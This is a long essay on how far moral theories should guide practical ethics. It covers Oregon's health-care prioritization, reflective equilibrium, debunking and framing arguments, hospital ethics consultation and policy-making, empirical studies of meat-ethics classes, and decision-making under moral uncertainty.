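In 1990 the commission followed its formula faithfully and got a ranking that bore almost no relation to other researchers' published estimates of cost-effectiveness. For the 1991 list, the commissioners relied much more on their own judgment and came closer to those estimates. The estimates presumably covered only some of the treatments, but anyone who wanted to get the most health for the money would probably have done better to trust the commissioners' judgment than their formula.

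However, the commissioners also seem to have rejected the principle. They could have kept the formula and looked for better figures, but instead they sorted treatments into 17 categories and put those that save people from sudden death and restore them fully at the top. Effectiveness and cost mattered mainly within a category. They then moved treatments by hand wherever the order still looked wrong. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) says over 70% of the entries were moved this way under the older method. DiPrete and Coffman say the commission learned that its formula could measure the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of treating it.

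The commissioners' priorities fit what bioethicists call the rule of rescue, the feeling that we must save an identifiable person from death even at a very high cost. British officials have given way to it too. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* recounts that NICE relaxed its limit for life-extending treatments in 2009 after the public opposed its refusals.

Eddy suggested that a utilitarian could include this feeling in the calculation, since people are glad to live in a place where others get rescued. But it is hard to imagine a survey that could measure the feeling precisely enough. If a million Oregonians each gained the equivalent of one healthy hour from knowing that the state would save the woman, that would add 114 years to the benefit of her operation, but if they each gained only a minute, it would add less than two years.

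Federal lawyers then argued that the public opinion survey the commission had relied on might have brought in prejudice against disabled people, and they made the commission remove the answers before the scheme could go ahead. Oregon has used successive versions of the list since the early 1990s, though COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) reports that the state plans to start phasing it out in January 2027.

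### Trusting the case

The commissioners were more certain that the list was wrong than that the reasoning behind it was right. Moore responded to scepticism in a similar way, saying that he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than he could be of any philosophical premise implying that he didn't know it. Likewise, someone who is certain that lying to a murderer is permissible can reject any principle that forbids it, even before she knows what is wrong with the argument for that principle.

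This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a long argument can go wrong in many places. But moral certainties differ between people and centuries, whereas everyone in the room can see Moore's pencil. The reasoning therefore works best for judgments that nearly everyone shares after thinking about them.

Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as "the data of ethics", comparable to what scientists observe. He thought that some of these convictions would turn out to be illusions, but that people should discard one only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, not just because it doesn't fit a theory.

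John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His method, reflective equilibrium, means adjusting judgments about cases, principles and background beliefs to one another until they cohere. Someone following it would:

1. Collect her considered judgments, leaving out any that she made when she was upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer.
2. Look for principles that account for them.
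3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever she finds less credible on reflection.
4. Compare the result with rival theories and with what she believes about people and society.
5. Go on revising until everything fits together.

The medical student might start with the Principle of Utility, because it explains why a hospital should use a scarce drug to save five patients rather than one. After considering the Transplant case, she adds that nobody may kill one person to save others. Then she notices that this rule also forbids diverting a runaway trolley towards one man to save five, which she had thought was permissible. She could change her mind about the trolley, or limit the rule to cases where the killer uses the victim's body. The limit seems arbitrary until she sees that it also explains her objection to experimenting on unwilling patients.

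Rawls treated some judgments as provisional fixed points, such as the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He was much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and he looked to principles for help with that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics, reflective equilibrium has become a widely accepted way to justify conclusions in that field. People who use it revise their theories in light of cases as much as they revise their handling of cases in light of theories, whereas people who follow the application model do only the second.

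One worry is that people can make their prejudices fit together. A slaveholder in 1750 could have made his opinions about property, religion and race fairly coherent. Considering rival theories would have given him a better chance of noticing his mistake, but the method doesn't guarantee that he would have found their criticisms persuasive.

### Trusting the theory

J. J. C. Smart was more willing than most utilitarians to overrule common opinion. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he considered a sheriff who can prevent a riot that will kill hundreds only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Smart accepted that utilitarianism could require this. When the theory conflicted with what most people think, he was inclined to say "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He preferred to test a theory against very general attitudes, such as benevolence, rather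 than reactions to particular cases. But he admitted that the sheriff's case made him unhappy even in his most utilitarian moods, and he hoped nobody would ever face such a choice.

Smart needed a reason to discount people's reactions, and Singer offered one in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). Many of our moral convictions may come from religions we have abandoned, odd ideas about sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. If so, it makes little sense to design a theory to fit them. This is a debunking argument, meant to cast doubt on a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

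In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer applied the argument to trolley cases. For millions of years, our ancestors could kill one another by pushing and hitting, so people may have evolved a strong aversion to doing so. Our ancestors had no switches, so they had no chance to evolve the same aversion to diverting a trolley with one. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone was available a million years ago.

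Greene drew similar conclusions from his brain-scanning experiments. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he argued that theories of duty like Kant's are largely attempts to justify emotional reactions that people would have anyway. He later compared such reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well for ordinary photographs. He thought it would be a miracle if they also worked for problems that neither evolution nor experience had prepared us for, such as what we owe to strangers on another continent.

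Selim Berker's reply in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) is largely convincing. To discredit the reaction to pushing someone, Greene must assume that it makes no moral difference whether a harm is up close and personal, and no brain scan could establish that. People who accept the assumption can see that the reaction responds to something irrelevant just by comparing the cases, so the scans add almost nothing. The scans also give people who reject it no reason to change their minds.

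Berker adds that evolution presumably shaped our concern for other people's welfare too. A debunker who rejects every evolved attitude must therefore reject the judgments that make utilitarianism attractive. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered this kind of objection in 2012 by arguing that natural selection favours concern for relatives and allies, and so can't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. But people may have reached that belief by extending their concern for relatives to everyone, in which case it is partly a product of evolution.

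People's reaction to Transplant is also harder to debunk than their reactions to the trolley cases. A surgeon who poisoned the young man by remote control would act just as badly as one who cut him open. So closeness and physical force can't fully explain the reaction, although they may make it stronger.

Another reason to distrust judgments about cases is that they can change with the wording or order of the cases, as experiments on philosophers have found. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), calculated from earlier studies that about 80% of people's judgments would stay the same under a different framing. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, in *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (2021), combined results from 109 articles on how judgments change when the same choice is described in terms of gains or losses, such as lives saved or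 lives lost. The average effect was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish striking results.

Under standard assumptions, an effect of 0.22 means that if 50% of people approve of an act under one description, about 59% will approve under the other. That difference matters in a close case and is a good reason not to base a theory on one difficult trolley problem. But it gives little reason to doubt a judgment that almost everyone shares. If 97% of people condemn the surgeon under one description, the figure might fall to about 95% under the other.

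Past errors are more worrying than framing effects, because the people who made them were so confident. For much of history, many thoughtful people accepted slavery, and most of them never doubted it. If asked, they would have called its permissibility a fixed point. Being equally certain about a case today doesn't rule out a similar mistake.

But this doesn't show that general theories are safer. Aristotle theorized that some people are slaves by nature, while John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial New Jersey, began to oppose slavery after reacting to one case. In the early 1740s, his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but he was so troubled that he told his employer and the buyer he thought slavery inconsistent with Christianity. He later refused to write such documents and spent years persuading other Quakers to free the people they held. His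 unease about the sale apparently came before his campaign, though his religious beliefs must have helped him understand it.

### The ignorance argument

A judgment can survive all these doubts and still fail to support the theory that it seems to fit. Hooker and Parfit both defend forms of rule-consequentialism partly by showing that it matches our considered judgments. Perl, in *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?*, argues that they aren't entitled to do this. One of Parfit's examples is an earthquake in which you can save your child's life only by crushing a stranger's toe without his consent. Parfit thinks you may, and most people would agree. The argument then goes as follows:

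1. If someone doesn't know the facts that would make a moral judgment true according to a theory, she shouldn't treat that judgment as evidence for the theory.
2. According to rule-consequentialism, whether you may crush the toe depends on what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule allowing it, and we don't know that.
3. So our judgment about the toe is no evidence for rule-consequentialism.

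Perl supports the first premise with an example about tax. Suppose a rich man thinks high taxes are unjust because of his own income, and would think so whatever their effects. If the justice of a tax depends on its effects, nobody should treat his opinion as evidence about it. Someone who judges that you may crush the toe, but has no idea what effects the rule would have, is in a similar position.

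Perl also compares moral knowledge with scientific knowledge. If Anne knows that a glass contains water and someone reliable tells her that water is H2O, she can normally conclude that the glass contains H2O. So if you know that you may crush the toe, and someone reliable tells you that rule-consequentialism is true, you should be able to conclude that a rule allowing people to crush toes in such emergencies has the best consequences. But it seems you couldn't conclude this without knowing something about the rule's effects.

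Mill might reply that societies have tested rules for thousands of years, and that our judgments reflect what they learned. Perl answers that even if a society has arrived at the best rules, that doesn't justify its members in believing those rules are the best. Their belief would be justified only if it came from a reliable process. Trial and error might be such a process, but it allowed many harmful rules to last for centuries, so a rule-consequentialist would have to explain which of our judgments it made reliable.

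The argument also counts against other theories. Scanlon's account of promises depends partly on the social effects of the principles that people might adopt. The argument does not count against Ross's theory, because his duties depend on facts that ordinary people can know, such as whether they made a promise. Utilitarians who apply their principle directly to acts are less vulnerable to it than Hooker, because they tend to rely on abstract claims, such as that it is better to do more good than less. Perl is sympathetic to rule-consequentialism and thinks the argument's mistake must be comparing moral knowledge with scientific knowledge. Anyone who says this has to explain why moral knowledge is different, which Perl believes is possible.

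If the argument works, people could use their reaction to Transplant as evidence against the Principle of Utility, but not as evidence for Hooker's alternative. The example stipulates the consequences of the surgeon's act, so utilitarians can't dismiss the reaction by saying that people don't know the relevant facts. But it doesn't stipulate what would happen if everyone accepted a rule against such killings.

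### Whether a theory can ever settle anything

Eddy defended Oregon's list partly by pointing out that people who already know what is important don't need cost-effectiveness analysis to find out. A similar objection applies to anyone who accepts a moral theory only when it agrees with what she already thinks. She would have made the same decisions without the theory, so it hasn't settled any moral questions for her.

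People who use reflective equilibrium can test a theory on clear cases and, if it does well, give it some weight in unclear ones. Suppose a theory has given the right verdict in nine out of ten cases where someone is sure of the answer, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. In a new case, the theory implies that she should act, but she is 60% confident that she shouldn't. If the theory is equally reliable here, the odds that she should act are 9 to 1 multiplied by 2 to 3, or 6 to 1. That is about 86%, so she should change her mind. If she had been 99% confident that she shouldn't act, the chance that the theory was right would be only about 8%.

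But rival theories may do equally well on the clear cases, many of which are clear because every serious theory gives the same answer. Utilitarians and Kantians agree that the daughter mustn't leave her father alone in a locked flat, and they would agree about most other things she is sure of. If their theories give different answers about the care home, she can't use her certainty about the locked flat to choose between them.

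A theory can also weaken a firmly held judgment by leading someone to look for reasons and find none. Bentham looked for a justification of the law against sex between men and found none. People who condemn the surgeon can also look for reasons for their reaction, and they will find some. The young man came for a check-up, he has done nothing to lose his claim to his own body, and the surgeon would be treating him as a store of spare parts.

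## What theories are good for in practical ethics

The Principle of Utility led Bentham to ask whom sex between men harmed. He concluded that it harmed nobody, and people who reject the principle could have checked that answer and used it themselves. But to conclude that the law against sex between men had no justification, he also had to assume that only harm can justify a punishment. Someone who denied this could accept everything he found out about harm and still defend the law.

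A person can use a theory to find a neglected consideration, or to show that someone's views are inconsistent, without believing the theory. To show a utilitarian that his opinion about organ sales doesn't follow from his principle, a critic only has to understand the principle. But anyone who cites a theory to justify an answer, or to extend familiar judgments to an unfamiliar case, needs the theory to be true, or at least reliable about cases of that kind.

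Suppose an official has to decide whether shrimp farms must stun their animals before killing them. A utilitarian would want to know whether shrimps can suffer. Kant thought that we owe duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people callous towards one another. His followers might therefore ask how the killing affects the workers. Both theories condemn torturing a person, but they give different reasons, and the official has to know which reason is right to extend that judgment to shrimps.

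### Four roles in a hospital

Hospital ethicists mostly help other people decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities wants consultants to suggest a range of ethically acceptable options and give a rationale for each, rather than make the decision themselves or accept whatever the family and staff agree on. Consultants therefore need some way of telling which options are acceptable.

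In *Four Roles of Ethical Theory in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magelssen, Pedersen and Førde accept that committee members with no training in theory can analyse a case well, but they think knowing some theories can help in four ways. Suppose a man with dementia once said he would hate a feeding tube, but a tube would now give him two more good years.

| Role of theory | How it might help with the feeding tube |
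|---|---|
| Noticing moral problems | The doctor sees a purely medical choice. A colleague who has read Kant asks whether the tube would override a decision the man made while he still could. |
| Analysing them | A member who knows utilitarianism asks how good the two years would be, and for whom. |
| Improving the discussion | The chair realises that the son is talking about consequences and the daughter about a promise, and asks each to answer the other. |
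| Encouraging reflection | A nurse who always favours treatment asks herself why. |

Committee members can do all of this without deciding which theory is true. Newson and McDougall (2016), in *Do We Need Ethical Theory to Achieve Quality Critical Engagement*, reply that members don't really need the theories either. They can learn to distinguish facts from values, recognise invalid arguments, clarify concepts and use thought experiments, and these skills cover the last three roles. Newson and McDougall also worry that technical language may distance doctors and nurses, who often have to act on the decision, from their own moral experience.

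They admit that problems may be harder to notice without theory, but suggest that staff could ask for a consultation whenever something makes them uncomfortable. This works only if the problem makes them uncomfortable. One of Oken's doctors who felt no unease about hiding a cancer diagnosis would never have asked for a consultation. He might have begun to doubt the policy if he had been required to ask whether his patients could agree to it.

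Magelssen and colleagues also list dangers in using theories. People who follow a theory too rigidly may ignore their own intuitions and imagination. They may frame a case around something irrelevant, for instance by treating a family's confusion about a prognosis as a conflict of rights. They may also misunderstand the theory. Someone who thinks Kant forbade ever treating a person as a means would have to stop medical students from learning on patients, even patients who had agreed.

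The most serious danger is probably that people choose a theory to fit a decision they have already made. Suppose each theory is as likely to support the feeding tube as to oppose it, independently of the others. A consultant who knows one theory has a 50% chance of finding support for the option he prefers, and one who knows three has about an 88% chance. So unless he is disciplined about which theory he uses, learning more of them mainly makes him better at defending the choice he already prefers.

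Terms borrowed from moral theories also cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Taxonomy of Theoretical Work in Bioethics* explains that the principle of autonomy in medical ethics combines parts of Kant's and Mill's theories. For Kant, a person is autonomous when he acts on a rational moral law, which is very different from getting the treatment he prefers. One commentator on the four roles therefore suggested that ethicists should consider the whole case as a committed follower of Kant or Mill would, instead of just borrowing a term from each. That seems right, but few hospital committees have time to learn two theories that well.

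### Making policy without a theory

Will Kymlicka argues that moral theory should have no place in making public policy on bioethical issues. He was writing in 1993 about new reproductive technologies, which several governments had set up commissions to study. He thinks a commission should work out whom a policy will affect and take their interests seriously, and that its members can do this without agreeing on what makes acts right.

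Commissioners are unlikely to agree on a moral theory, and citizens may reasonably ask why they should live under a commissioner's favourite one. *Moral Epistemology*, an essay on the basis of public policy, suggests that some grounds for a moral belief may be fit to guide personal conduct but not to justify what official bodies do. For example, a patient may refuse a feeding tube because of her religion, but a health minister shouldn't refuse to fund feeding tubes because of his own.

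Robert Fullinwider thinks policymakers should start from common morality, existing social practices and the norms of institutions. He and Kymlicka both favour something like the approach that Poama calls constructive in *Two Types of Public Policy Ethics*. On this approach, people form a view about a policy independently of any one foundational theory. On the applied approach, they must ultimately derive their view from a theory that resolves their moral disagreement.

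Fullinwider warns that existing practices are full of bad theory, and removing it is a job for philosophers. The encyclopedia's taxonomy gives an example from end-of-life care. Doctors used to justify withdrawing a ventilator or feeding tube by saying they were "merely omitting" to treat the patient. In a 1983 report drafted for a US presidential commission, philosophers attacked this distinction between acting and omitting. A doctor who pulls out a feeding tube omits to feed the patient, but she also acts, and it is unclear which description should count. The taxonomy adds that such decisions should depend on things like the effect on the patient's well-being.

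Anyone can point out, without having a theory, that a distinction such as the one between causing harm and letting it happen is vague. The claim that the distinction is morally irrelevant is much more controversial. In experiments, most people judge causing harm to be worse than letting it happen, and many philosophers who reject consequentialism agree. So philosophers who remove bad theory may be replacing it with a disputed theory of their own.

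Norman Daniels's work on health care shows that Rawls's theory can leave even a sympathetic user without guidance. Daniels argued that illness matters to justice because it narrows the range of lives open to a person, and that society should protect everyone's fair share of opportunities. This is a good argument for giving everyone access to health care. But suppose a budget can pay for only one of two treatments. The first would raise a severely ill patient from 20% to 40% of normal functioning, and the second a less ill patient from 60% to 95%. The first patient is worse off, but the second would gain more. Daniels's theory gives both patients a claim to treatment but doesn't settle whose claim is stronger.

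To settle such questions fairly, he and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a procedure with four conditions:

1. The people who set priorities publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
2. They rely on reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant.
3. They let others challenge a decision, and revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Someone makes sure that they meet the first three conditions.

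NICE already does much of this, since it publishes its reasoning, consults patients and companies, and hears appeals. But two committees could both follow the procedure and fund different patients. Daniels could call both decisions fair, though the patients who lose out may not be satisfied. Theory still has a smaller role in the second condition, because it is needed to explain why how ill a patient is should be relevant and his race should not.

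An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics discusses another limitation of Rawls's theory as a guide to policy. Rawls described a perfectly just society, in which everyone complies with just rules. His description doesn't include a ranking of the imperfect reforms open to a government now, or account for the burdens of moving to a just society. People who have paid for private health insurance for thirty years, for instance, could fairly complain if a government abolished it overnight because a just society wouldn't have it. Wolff, in *Conclusion*, similarly warns against applying a theory "neat". He observes that philosophers are used to stressing their differences because, unlike policymakers, they are under no pressure to agree.

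### Whether to teach theories

Charles Harris, who writes on engineering ethics, argued that moral theories often help to resolve dilemmas and that practical ethics needs all the help it can get. Michael Davis replied that it needs only help that is worth the effort. He accepted that a theory could lead students to notice an issue, look for a relevant fact or think of another option. But learning to use one takes a lot of time, and he thought at least one easier method works just as well.

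Davis has elsewhere recommended a short list of tests, such as asking whether an option does less harm than the alternatives, whether you would still favour it if you were the person affected by it, and whether you would want to read about it in a newspaper. An engineering student can learn these in an afternoon, without knowing that they draw on utilitarian and Kantian ideas. Davis's argument depends on whether the tests work as well as a term studying Kant and Mill, which is an empirical question.

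*How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?* (Davis 2017) adds that students usually take only "big ideas" from philosophers, without the distinctions and arguments that made those ideas defensible. From Kant they may learn to do what is right whatever the consequences, and from Mill to seek the best consequences whatever ordinary morality requires. Davis also thinks that a philosopher who applies her theory to abortion is often mainly testing the theory, by showing that it gives a definite and plausible answer, and that another topic would have served her equally well.

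Rob Lawlor and David Benatar had a similar argument about medical students. In 2007, Lawlor wrote that courses in applied ethics should not discuss moral theories extensively. He argued that students can't take in all the complications, but learn a caricature if teachers leave them out. He also compared the theories to a physicist's theory of everything. Someone who wants to understand motion, he argued, should study motion, and would be foolish to wait for a single theory that explained all of physics.

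Benatar replied that non-philosophers often appeal to theoretical frameworks "without realizing it". A student who says that a policy must be right because it saves the most lives should probably hear about Transplant. A teacher can explain the case in ten minutes without presenting utilitarianism as a method for answering questions. Lawlor's objection is much stronger against courses that begin with three weeks of theories and then ask students to apply whichever they like best.

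### What students bought after a class on meat

A class on one specific argument can apparently change what students do. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it. Cokelet and Singer expected that they would. Schwitzgebel, who had found that ethicists behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable effect.

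Researchers studied four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. Some discussion groups read an article by James Rachels against eating meat, while the others read one by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group then discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related film. Afterwards, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students who had paid with their student cards.

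Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with some changes. This time all 730 students read Rachels, and about half watched a film with footage from factory farms. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students from outside the courses. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most small snacks.

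| | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| First study: charity | 52% | 52% |
| First study: meat | 52% | 45% |
| Second study: no class | 52% | 53% |
| Second study: meat, with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study: meat, without film | 50% | 47% |

The fall in meat purchases among students who didn't see the film could easily be chance. When the researchers counted every purchase, meat fell from 30% to 25% of that group's purchases, which was barely statistically significant. Students' opinions changed at least as much without the film as with it. So there is good evidence that the classes as a whole reduced meat purchases, but only weak evidence that reading and discussion were enough without the film.

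In the first study, every teaching assistant who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, so students might have been copying someone they liked. That looks less likely after the second study, in which most of the assistants ate meat and purchases fell by about as much in their classes. But the first study found only a weak link between a student's opinion of factory farming and what the student bought (a correlation of −0.13). Some students may have been reacting to disgust or to their classmates' opinions. The first study also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, only 10% of those who used a voucher chose a vegetarian meal, although too few students used them to rule out a modest effect.

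Other research makes the general result more credible. The 2023 paper describes a separate experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 students in ten economics classes. Half of the classes learned about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet and the effects of meat on the climate, and the other half learned about economic inequality. Among students taught about meat, it fell from about 58% of purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its original level by the end of the academic year. It stayed roughly constant among the other students. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports that 73% of British students who had watched a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who had watched an unrelated one.

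Rachels argued that the meat industry makes animals suffer a great deal, and that our enjoyment of the taste is not a good enough reason for this. He did not ask students to accept the Principle of Utility. Most people already agree that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a minor pleasure, so a student needs only some facts about farms to reach his conclusion. Singer's famine argument also relies on a mid-level principle. But such arguments don't always persuade. The students who read Singer on charity were slightly less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries.

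### Deciding between theories one half believes

Someone who can't tell which theory is true may still find one more credible than another. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that she should treat this much as she treats uncertainty about facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a theory, its choiceworthiness. When she can compare these amounts across theories, she should:

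1. Decide how confident she is in each theory.
2. Work out how choiceworthy each option is according to each theory.
3. Multiply each of these figures by her confidence in the theory.
4. Add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose the daughter who promised never to put her father in a care home is 60% confident in the Principle of Utility and 40% confident in a theory on which promises matter in themselves. She thinks he has a 70% chance of settling in a home. On her original welfare figures, moving him then has an expected value of −4 and home care has a value of −10, so moving him is better by 6. On the other theory, she judges breaking her promise to be worse than keeping it by the equivalent of 20 units. In the table, home care has a value of zero on both theories, since only the differences matter.

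| | Principle of Utility (60%) | Promises matter in themselves (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep him at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move him | +6 | −20 | −4.4 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 20. She should therefore keep him at home, even though she thinks moving him is probably right. Moving him would be a greater wrong if the second theory were true than keeping him at home would be if the Principle of Utility were true. The answer would change only if she were more than about 77% confident in the Principle of Utility.

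This method lets her act without knowing which theory is true, but she still needs a verdict from each. If her father's chance of settling is 60%, moving him comes to −12 and both theories favour home care, but she can't reliably tell 60% from 70%.

She also needs to compare amounts of wrongness across theories, and neither theory provides a way to convert one theory's amounts into the other's. If breaking the promise is as bad as losing 5 units of welfare, rather than 20, moving him scores +1.6 and she should do it. The answer changes at 9 units, and it is hard to see how she could find out whether the true figure is above or below that.

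Some theories don't measure how much worse one option is than another. Kant's tests sort maxims into permissible and impermissible, and anyone who assigns numbers to them is adding something Kant left out. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and his co-authors propose a kind of weighted vote. With two options, the more credible side wins. If the daughter's second theory only ranked her options and she used such a vote, she would have to move her father, because 60% beats 40%. So the advice she gets depends on whether the wrongness of breaking a promise comes in amounts, a question most people have never considered.

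An absolute prohibition is even more awkward. If she treats breaking it as infinitely wrong, a 0.1% chance that the prohibition is correct outweighs any finite benefit of breaking it. If she gives the wrong a finite value, she is no longer treating the prohibition as absolute.

The method is more useful when the possible wrongs are very unequal. Suppose a student is only 20% confident that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. If it is wrong, buying it is W units worse than not buying it. If it isn't, he loses c units of enjoyment by giving it up. He should give it up if 0.2W is more than 0.8c, that is, if W is more than four times c. Suppose he thinks W would be about thirty times c, given how much the animals suffer. Even if he has overestimated W sevenfold, he still has the right answer.
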